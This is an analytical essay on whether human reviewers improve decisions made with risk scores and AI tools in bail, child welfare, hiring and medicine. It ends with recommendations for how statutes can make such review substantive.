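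Loomis's case gives little reason to expect warnings to help much. The judge had the corrections department's caution and still cited the score. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that the score had received "little or no weight". That may be true, but no one else could check it, and the judge may not have been able to either.

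### Testing the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested Wisconsin's approach in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to consider past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended.

The court's warnings changed how confident participants felt and how likely they thought defendants were to reoffend. But the warnings did not affect whether participants granted bail, and they did not make participants better at identifying who would reoffend within two years. The results were nearly the same when the researchers worded the warnings more plainly and added that the predictions were not very accurate.

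A warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing their decision. For example, someone who denies bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50% will still deny it if a warning lowers their estimate from 80% to 65%.

A stronger intervention changed decisions for the worse. Combining graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers led participants to follow the tool less often, but they did so when its advice was closer to the truth. A regulator who looked only at how often people followed the tool might have concluded that the warning had reduced automation bias.

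An earlier experiment suggests that the computer predictions may have had little influence on people, leaving the warnings little to counteract. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 people read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction and a note that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer.

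The lay participants changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%), and 50 of those changes went against the program's advice. Their agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%. Agreement rose by the same 5.6 points in Dane County, where judges were deciding real cases. The exact match is surely a coincidence, but it is some reason to take experiments on lay people seriously.

Participants' accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, which implies that about 230 of the changes corrected a mistake and about 160 introduced one. If participants had copied the program every time, they would have been right in 68% of cases.

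Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tested whether feedback or payment would make people follow the advice more. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended had no such effect, even if the advice was mostly correct at first. Neither did paying them for accurate predictions. They followed the advice more only when they were paid to follow it. Each version of the experiment had 20 participants, so the researchers could have missed moderate effects.

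Nobody went to jail because of a participant's answer in either experiment. A judge deciding a real case might take a warning more seriously, or might stop noticing it after seeing it in a hundred reports.

### Reasons in Kentucky and New Jersey

A rule that makes it more work for judges to disagree with a score could have a similar effect to paying them to agree. Kentucky's rule added almost no work, since a judge could say "flight risk" on the phone without identifying anything about the defendant that suggested flight.

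New Jersey requires more of its judges, who must read the PSA scores and a staff recommendation into the record at a hearing that involves lawyers for both sides. The state introduced the PSA statewide in a reform that took effect in January 2017 and nearly eliminated money bail. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. Pretrial staff combine the scores with state policies on particular charges, then recommend release without conditions, one of four levels of monitoring, or no release.

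In New Jersey, a judge whose release order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" must explain why in the release document (New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release*, 2021). A judge who orders detention must always give written findings and reasons (New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release*, 2023).

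| Recommendation | Judge's order | Written explanation required? |
|---|---|---|
| Release on certain terms | Release on those terms | No |
| Release on certain terms | Release on stricter or looser terms | Yes |
| No release | Release | Yes |
| Any | Detention | Yes |

In *State v. Baker* (2017), the Supreme Court of New Jersey enforced the duty to give written reasons. A trial judge had departed from a recommendation to detain without giving any, and the court sent the case back for them. But a judge who writes an explanation after an appeal may be defending the decision instead of recording the thinking behind it.

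Reasons were more useful in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018). Mercedes faced charges involving a road-rage shooting and, after a later arrest, 349 bags of heroin. Pretrial staff recommended against release in both cases, but the trial judge decided to release him. The judge said, among other things, that the PSA in the drug case had wrongly counted the shooting charges as already pending.

The Supreme Court agreed that this was a mistake in the PSA. But it criticized the judge for treating two drug convictions as one, giving little weight to nine missed court dates, and discounting the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant. It sent the case back and kept Mercedes's release on hold. The override therefore contained one real correction and, in the higher court's view, three errors. The court could separate them only because it had the judge's reasoning. If the judge had recorded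 only "flight risk" or "not a flight risk", the court could not have seen either the correction or the errors.

The same ruling covered Hassan Travis, whose judge had followed the recommendation. Travis scored 1 out of 6 on both PSA scales and had no convictions or missed court dates. The recommendation was still against release, because state policy required that for certain charges, including his robbery charge, whatever the score. A court rule allowed judges to treat such a recommendation as enough evidence to justify detention. Travis's judge gave other reasons too, but the rule would have let a judge jail someone with a minimal risk score by citing only the recommendation.

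The Supreme Court changed the rule so that a recommendation based only on the charge can no longer justify detention by itself, unless the charge is murder or carries a life sentence. The court also let people already detained on that basis alone ask for a new hearing.

### The cost of disagreeing

A judge who releases someone in New Jersey has to write an explanation only when departing from the recommendation. To see how this could affect decisions, suppose a judge counts all mistakes equally and believes there is a chance *p* that a recommendation is wrong. Overriding it produces an average gain of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, correct decisions. If writing the explanation is as unwelcome to the judge as losing *c* correct decisions, the judge will override only when

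2*p* − 1 > *c*.

Without the paperwork, *c* is zero and the judge overrides the recommendation whenever *p* is above 50%. If *c* is 0.2, *p* has to be above 60%, so a judge who is 55% sure that the recommendation is wrong will still follow it.

Whether this makes decisions better or worse depends on the judge. In the invented example below, the tool is right in 70 cases out of 100, and the duty to explain makes each judge drop half of their good overrides and half of their bad ones.

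| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled judge, no duty to explain | 20 | 16 | 4 | 82 |
| Skilled judge, must explain departures | 10 | 8 | 2 | 76 |
| Unskilled judge, no duty to explain | 20 | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| Unskilled judge, must explain departures | 10 | 3 | 7 | 66 |

The duty brings both judges closer to the tool's 70. In a court like the mid-Atlantic city's, where most judges' overrides reduced accuracy, this could improve decisions on average. But the improvement would come from less review, and the best reviewers would correct fewer errors.

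The duty to give reasons could work better than this if judges dropped their weakest overrides first. A judge who struggles to put a reason into words may realize there isn't a good one. We can't tell from Kentucky or New Jersey how often that happens, because both states changed many other things when they introduced their rules.

Requiring reasons for every decision would remove the incentive to agree with the tool, since judges would have to write something either way. It would also take more time, and judges with many cases might resort to stock phrases. New Jersey already requires reasons for every detention order, which may discourage judges from jailing people whom the tool recommended releasing.

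A legislature can also change which judges have to explain their decisions by changing the recommendation. Since June 2022, New Jersey law has required pretrial staff to recommend no release for people charged with certain gun offenses, according to a New Jersey Judiciary directive (2022). In 2026 the Judiciary told legislators that judges still make the final decision, but can order detention only if the prosecutor asks for it. However, a judge who releases one of these defendants must now justify departing from a "risk assessment", even though the recommendation comes from the legislature, not from a prediction.

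The New Jersey Judiciary also gave legislators figures on gun charges for the year to June 2025. Of 146 charges that made a defendant eligible for detention, 74 involved someone who was detained. The judiciary couldn't say how often prosecutors had asked for detention, so this is not an adherence rate.

### Asking someone else to approve

Another possible safeguard is to require a second person to approve any departure. New Jersey's hearings work somewhat like this when a prosecutor asks the judge for monitoring that differs from the tool's recommendation. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (2021) draws on observations of a random sample of 372 hearings in two of the state's courts. Prosecutors sought departures in 16% of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision.

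Prosecutors, unsurprisingly, mostly wanted stricter terms. Judges had to approve the departures and allowed most of them, and they may have had good reason to. ICE supervisors, by contrast, blocked some departures, overruling officers' decisions to release people more often after the tool stopped recommending release.

Supervisors who fear blame for a release as much as officers do will probably block lenient departures more readily than harsh ones, so even a skeptical second reviewer may correct errors in only one direction.

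### Judges facing an election

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested whether public scrutiny makes officials more careful by studying bail judges running for reelection in competitive partisan races. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

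A high-risk defendant is probably about as dangerous a month before an election as a month after it. If a judge would override a recommendation to detain in one month but follow it in the other, the decision must depend partly on something other than the defendant's risk. The return to normal after the election suggests that the judges had been avoiding the one mistake voters can see, a crime by someone a judge released.

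The small change in misconduct doesn't prove that the extra detentions were needless. Suppose judges detained three more of every 100 defendants before an election, and each had a 40% chance of misconduct if released. That would prevent only about one case per 100 defendants, which would be hard to detect. But Angelova and colleagues reasonably conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

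The appeals court judges in *Mercedes* examined the reasons for a decision without waiting to see whether the defendant committed a crime. They could therefore fault a careless release that turned out well, or a detention that rested on too little evidence, which voters rarely have the information to do.

### Explanations and training

An explanation of the score can help a reviewer find a wrong input. The trial judge in *Mercedes* could see that the PSA had counted a pending charge and could compare it with the facts of the case. Loomis could also check the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report. But because the weights were secret, neither he nor the judge could calculate how much a wrong answer would have changed his score.

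A judge can find a wrong input more easily than a wrong prediction. If every input is accurate, the judge can learn from an explanation why the score is high, but not whether this defendant is an exception. The judge needs information that the score doesn't use, and the skill to use it, to recognize an exception.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tests a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person deciding. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than when they received advice every time. This approach could work for a court that uses a score as optional help, but it fits poorly with mandated human review, because people can't review an output they haven't seen. The gains may also be small, as they were in the Dane County analysis of when to show judges the PSA.

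Training could instead try to teach judges what the best reviewers do. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the less skilled ones reported placing far more importance on demographic factors such as race. The researchers suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford money bail. This is more specific than a general warning, and a court could test it by training a randomly chosen half of its judges first. But the survey relied on judges' own accounts of their decisions, and skilled judges may not know why their decisions are better.

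## How far do these findings apply to other AI systems?

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study made a good tool's decisions worse, and hiring managers seem to do the same. Child welfare workers appear to do better, probably because they can look up facts that a score left out or got wrong. Doctors who check messages drafted by language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let many errors through. Findings from courts therefore apply to some AI systems more than others, depending largely on what the reviewer can find out without the system.

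### What makes courts unusual

Most court tools are simple and rarely change. A judge can read the PSA's nine factors in a minute, and the same answers always produce the same score, though Riley found that counties fill in those answers differently, for instance over which earlier crimes count as violent. By contrast, a company can replace the language model behind its software several times a year, and the new version may make different mistakes. This should make review worse, because reviewers who have learned where the old version goes wrong have to learn the new version's mistakes.

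Judges are also experienced and hard to punish for disagreeing with a score. An insurance clerk with a daily quota is in a weaker position, and may notice a mistake but let it stand to avoid trouble. Such reviewers will probably correct fewer errors, but like New Jersey judges who must explain their departures from a score, they may also introduce fewer.

At many bail hearings, the defendant or a lawyer can point out a wrong entry in the record or supply a fact that the tool doesn't use. Reviewers who see only a file don't get this help, so they probably do worse. The difference may be small, though, because meeting the person can also mislead a reviewer.

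Courts eventually learn whether a released defendant came back. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this gives researchers a much clearer benchmark than they would have for the legal correctness of an opinion or the right amount of damages. Without a benchmark, reviewers can't learn from their mistakes and nobody can tell whether their overrides help. But the benchmark in bail is incomplete, because judges never find out how the people they jailed would have behaved. Review should work better than it does in bail when a reviewer can check the answer immediately, such as whether a case cited in an AI-written brief exists.

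### Child welfare workers with their own records

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a computer calculates from public records about the family. The system labeled a case "mandatory screen-in" if it predicted a high enough risk that the child would end up in foster care. Workers could decline to investigate those cases only with a supervisor's approval.

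Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some facts, so workers had seen incorrect scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did even better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

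The workers did use the score, although this pattern alone doesn't show it, because the caller's story would often have led them to the riskier families anyway. Among families whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They seem to have given the score some weight while continuing to rely on other information.

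The fault also caused errors that were easy to catch, because the inputs were wrong and workers had the correct records in another system. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both the records and this experience may explain the good results, and ask whether people who start work after a tool arrives would do as well. A bail judge who hears only "moderate" over the telephone has no separate records to consult.

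Cheng and colleagues studied race in the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Soon after publication, the county sent them better data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The gap below is the difference between the share of Black children and the share of white children who were investigated.

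| | Original analysis | Corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap if the tool had decided alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap in workers' decisions with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about race held after the correction, but the finding about accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show whether the workers or the tool was more accurate.

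The word "reduce" may slightly overstate what the workers did. In the corrected data, the gap was already 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so they mostly prevented the tool from widening it. The comparison also assumes that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 58% of children, more than the workers investigated. The same problem arose in Dane County, where the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, but it doesn't explain the whole result here. If workers had investigated only the children with a mandatory label, about 26% of the total, the gap would still have been 11.7 points. But a smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer if one group of children really was in more danger.

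Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to the children in a randomized trial (N = 4,681) in another American county, where teams of about five people decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score similar to Allegheny's, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the overall number of investigations did not change.

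The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their written notes suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to search for a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, though they could not test this directly because removing the workers was legally and practically impossible.

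These results are much more encouraging than those of the Dane County trial, where the PSA had no detectable benefit. The child welfare teams had information from the call and from earlier contact with the family, and they discussed each case as a group. They also decided whether to investigate, and an investigation can protect a child, whereas cash bail seems to have changed the behavior of only about 5% of defendants in Dane County.

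### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring looks more like bail. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that used an online test to fill low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers also had interviews and résumés, and could hire whomever they preferred.

The test was useful, since people hired after its introduction stayed in their jobs about 25% longer. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

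When managers chose yellow applicants over green ones and their firms hired the green applicants a month or more later, the green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones, though that estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer for red applicants, who left sooner than the green and yellow applicants they were chosen over, by 14% and 12% respectively. If managers usually made these exceptions because the interview revealed something the test had missed, the applicants they chose should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

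The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all took other jobs would wrongly appear to have rejected them. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes it less likely that missing offer data explain it. The result is some evidence that meeting applicants face to face doesn't guarantee good overrides. These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Managers who hire for complex jobs in their own teams may do better.

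### Radiologists who trust AI too little or too much

Radiologists have more useful private information, but they don't always combine it well with the AI's predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays. Sometimes they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI lacked.

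Confident predictions from the AI helped radiologists, but uncertain ones did harm. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of their own judgments, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

The second mistake can make a radiologist overconfident. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray triples those odds to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%. The AI then flags the patient because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, but a radiologist who counts it separately triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, and puts the chance at 69%.

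The researchers calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The AI dates from 2019, so its accuracy may not reflect that of newer systems. The double counting could happen with any system that uses the same evidence as its reviewer.

Radiologists have also trusted AI far too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience offered only partial protection. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

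People's trust in an AI can change quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year after the hospital system introduced it, and 12% in the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges followed the recommendations less often over time.

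The software also recorded how often radiologists moved their cursor over the AI's alerts to look at them. Radiologists who looked at 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings, the same rate as those who looked at 45%. The first group apparently paid little attention to the AI, while the second examined its findings closely.

### Checking what a language model writes

A reviewer of a risk score has one number to accept or reject, while a language model may produce a whole letter that is mostly correct but contains one dangerous sentence. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors.

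Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reports. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Training does not eliminate the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice given to one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

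Doctors seem less deferential in their everyday work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them between October 2023 and August 2024. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments of patients being referred to specialists. They could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not.

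Low use does not prove careful review, and neither did Kentucky's low adherence. Some doctors may discard every draft out of habit, but doctors often have good reason to reject one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and tested several language models on them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. A doctor who knows the patient can supply that context, much as Allegheny's workers could consult their own records.

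These experiments all come from medicine. An official who checks an AI-drafted decision about welfare benefits may know much less about the applicant than a doctor knows about a patient, and may do worse.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

The simple scores that courts use leave plenty of errors to find. Newer systems may leave few. Suppose a tool is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *s* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. Review improves accuracy only if

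*s*(1 − *a*) > *fa*.

The table follows one invented reviewer, who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 10% of correct answers, through 1,000 cases with three different tools.

| Tool's correct answers | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Correct answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 180 | 70 | 810 |
| 900 | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| 950 | 30 | 95 | 885 |

The reviewer is equally skilled each time but improves only the weakest tool. To improve the best one, the reviewer would have to change no more than about 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. A review requirement that helps when an agency first buys a system could therefore do harm after the system is upgraded.

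In medicine, some AI systems already outperform doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly split 50 physicians into a group with access to a language model and a group without it. The group with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

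That model is now old, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that some later trials have found larger benefits when doctors have training in AI or work with it more interactively. But a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone, as Medical Economics reported in August 2026.

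The gap has since become very large in some tests. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). If the system and a physician made unrelated mistakes, only the system would be right in about 53 of 100 such cases, and only the physician in about six. A physician who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would therefore lose nearly nine correct diagnoses for every one gained.

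But Microsoft's physicians worked without the system and did not review its answers. Recognizing that a diagnosis is wrong may be much easier than finding the right one, and a doctor with a real patient may know something that a simulated case leaves out. The 83% and 36% don't measure how good such a doctor's overrides would be. They do suggest that a doctor should override the system only for a specific reason, such as a missing test result, and not just because of a different opinion about the same facts.

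### When the system can argue back

A language model can answer a reviewer's doubts with further arguments, which a risk score can't do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

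A persuasive system would probably prevent some good overrides and some bad ones. The reviewer of the tool with 900 correct answers corrects 60 errors and spoils 90 correct answers, which leaves 870 correct. If the system's arguments prevent half of each kind of override, the total rises to 885, still below the 900 the tool gets without review. If they prevent two-thirds of the bad overrides but only a third of the good ones, the total is 910, and review becomes worthwhile. The effect depends on whether the system's arguments are more convincing when its answers are right.

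This remains a guess, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not study people reviewing an AI's decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. An AI's explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

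### Errors that anyone could spot

Some general-purpose systems may be easier to review than a bail score. Nobody can tell that a forecast of a missed court date is false just by reading it, but a clerk with no special training could notice if an AI-drafted letter about housing benefits had the wrong tenant's name, an incorrect rent total or a citation to a rule that doesn't exist. The clerk would also have little reason to change a correct letter. If the reviewer in the table made only 1% of correct answers wrong instead of 10%, review would raise even the best tool's total, from 950 to about 970.

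This is a good argument for keeping a reviewer, provided the reviewer checks the system's output. In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more over time on systems that simply gave them the answer. When the system later made mistakes, these people were worse at detecting even obvious ones. Most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation also let errors through, although they were well qualified to judge a message to a patient.

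Errors that are easy to spot may also become rarer as the systems improve. A clerk can see at once that a letter has the wrong name on it, but has to open the tenant's file to find out that a correctly addressed, well-written letter is based on last year's income.

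## What should a statute say to make review substantive?

A statute can give reviewers authority, time and information, but there is little evidence that any wording makes poor reviewers better. The most useful addition to current laws would be a duty to measure whether review improves decisions, by recording every output, decision and reason and comparing the decisions with what happened afterwards. If review makes decisions worse, the legislature will need a stronger remedy, such as a binding default or a ban on the tool.

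Many review laws fall into what Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from engineers' old habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", then dividing the work accordingly. If an inconsistent judge can override a consistent algorithm, the decisions will be inconsistent too, though a lawmaker with such a list may expect them to combine the judge's flexibility with the algorithm's consistency. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose a specific role for the person, and to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

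### State what review is for

A statute should state the purpose of review. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a Virginia judge who is lenient toward a 20-year-old with a high risk score is reviewing well or badly. Review could have at least three purposes, and each needs different statutory wording and a different test of whether judges are reviewing well.

| Purpose | Reviewer's duty, in substance | Test of success |
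|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Depart from the output when the evidence shows that it is probably wrong | Do departures fix more errors than they cause? |
| Applying values | Depart only for reasons on a list, such as youth or the care of a child | Do reviewers keep to the list and treat similar people alike? |
| Hearing the person | Listen to the person's account and answer it | Did the person have a real chance to speak, and did the decision address what they said? |

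The purpose of review also determines which cases need a reviewer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who takes part in every decision, as GDPR Article 22 seems to require, from one who supervises a system and can step in, as the EU AI Act requires. It argues that a supervisor who can really monitor the system may protect people better than someone who approves every case without much thought. A legislature that wants to correct errors could therefore have a few skilled reviewers check the outputs most likely to be wrong, while one that wants to give every defendant a hearing needs a judge in every case.

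A clause about errors should cover the reviewer's mistakes as well as the machine's. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls oversight effective when it makes harms rarer and less severe, including harms that human intervention introduces. Under that definition, oversight by a judge who corrects 8 errors and adds 12 is not effective.

The rest of the statute has to agree with its stated purpose. New York law requires judges to impose only what is necessary to bring a defendant back to court. But it also lists factors they must consider, and *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) points out that some of these may not predict court attendance. Since 2022 the list has included whether the alleged crime caused "serious harm". A judge can therefore cite the list to justify setting bail because of the charge, even when the law's purpose would support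 releasing the defendant.

The main benefit of a purpose clause is that auditors would know what to measure. Its main drawback is political, because legislators have to say openly which values count. There is good evidence that reviewers pursue their own aims when the law gives them discretion, but none that a purpose clause stops them.

### Give the reviewer the means to disagree

A statute could pair each condition for good review with a way to check it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, takes this approach.

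| Condition | Wording in substance | How to check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer may change any output, and the employer may not punish a departure made in good faith | Compare promotions and pay for reviewers who depart often and rarely | Careless reviewers are harder to discipline |
| Time | Every case gets at least as long as a competent reviewer needed in trials | Median review time against that minimum | More staff |
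| Competence | The reviewer regularly passes a test of finding planted errors without help | Share of planted errors found | Writing the tests, and time away from real cases |
| Information | The reviewer has the original evidence and at least one relevant source that the system did not use | Spot checks for missing files | Collecting and protecting more personal data |

Legal authority to override a system is not enough if a clerk loses a bonus for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding not harm the careers of staff whose employers measure how many cases they finish. The European Commission also considered whether reviewers have authority in practice, in draft guidelines open for consultation until June 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), adding a person does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk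 class under the draft if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

Giving reviewers enough time is the most expensive condition to meet. An office that reviews 200 cases a day needs just under seven hours of staff time at two minutes per case, and more than 33 hours at ten minutes per case.

A planted error is a mistake that the employer puts into a practice case, such as a missed court date that belongs to someone else. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors is better than requiring experience or a law degree, neither of which predicted skill among the mid-Atlantic judges. But the test works better for wrong inputs than for wrong predictions, because nobody knows which predictions about jailed people were wrong.

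The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers more information. Allegheny County's workers caught errors by looking at other records, and radiologists improved when they saw the patient's clinical history. The case for giving reviewers more time rests mostly on common sense and on what judges told Esthappan. Reviewers also need the authority to override the AI, but that is clearly not sufficient, since Kentucky's judges and ICE's officers both had it. According to research that Green cites, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

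A statute should also say who is responsible for a mistake when these conditions are missing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against scapegoating reviewers for failures outside their control. If an agency allows two minutes for a file that takes ten to read, the agency should be responsible for what the reviewer missed.

### Separate the forecast from the advice

The law could require a system to show its forecast separately from its recommendation, and to name whoever chose the cut-off that turns one into the other. A judge would see, for example, that about 20 in 100 people with this score miss court and that the legislature recommends release when the figure is below 30, instead of only "moderate risk, release". A judge who disagreed with the recommendation could then record whether they disputed the forecast or the cut-off, which court records now leave unclear.

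Research in other settings suggests that how a risk result is presented can affect what professionals decide. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* found no earlier study of this effect on pretrial recommendations, so there is little evidence for any particular display. Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient than the score alone had, and a possible drawback of displaying it as merely somebody's policy is that this effect might weaken.

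To reduce automation bias, the law could also make reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study that attributed to this bias 45.5% of the errors 40 clinicians made when reading knee scans with AI help. Green also cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved people's work with algorithms.

Recording a reviewer's provisional decision before they see the tool's output would show how often the output changed their mind, which an adherence rate cannot show. Goh and colleagues had data on 251,917 New York City arraignments but could not tell whether judges had considered the tool's recommendations.

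However, people may stick to their first answer, as participants in the Broward County experiment mostly did. The extra step also makes no sense when someone is reviewing an output on appeal.

### Ask for reasons and allow an appeal

New Jersey's judges must explain a release that departs from the recommendation, which makes agreement the easier choice. A better clause would require judges to give a short reason in every case, naming the fact that mattered most and whether the system had used it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends checking agreements as well as disagreements.

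Writing full reasons in every case would take too long in a busy court. Reviewers could instead fully explain one decision in ten, selected by a computer after they have decided. If selection did not depend on whether the reviewer had agreed with the tool, disagreeing would create no extra work. Reviewers might still use stock phrases, and nobody seems to have tested this design. The best support for it is the *Mercedes* case, in which a higher court could check an override because it had the judge's reasons.

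The affected person should receive the output, the inputs and the reasons, and be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The deadline for deciding the appeal matters as much as the right to one, because a slow appeal can be useless. Keith White spent 83 days in jail before trial, so an appeal that took three months would not have helped him. The statute should also specify whether the appeal body decides the case afresh or only looks for serious mistakes. *Judging Risk* observes that other areas of law have detailed rules on risk assessment, including standards for judicial review, and that criminal justice lacks them.

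An appeal can help people besides the person who brings it, as when Hassan Travis's case led New Jersey to change a rule that affected other defendants. But defendants do not appeal lenient mistakes, and many people who suffer harsh ones will not know how to appeal. Appeals are therefore a poor measure of how often reviewers make mistakes.

### Record what reviewers do

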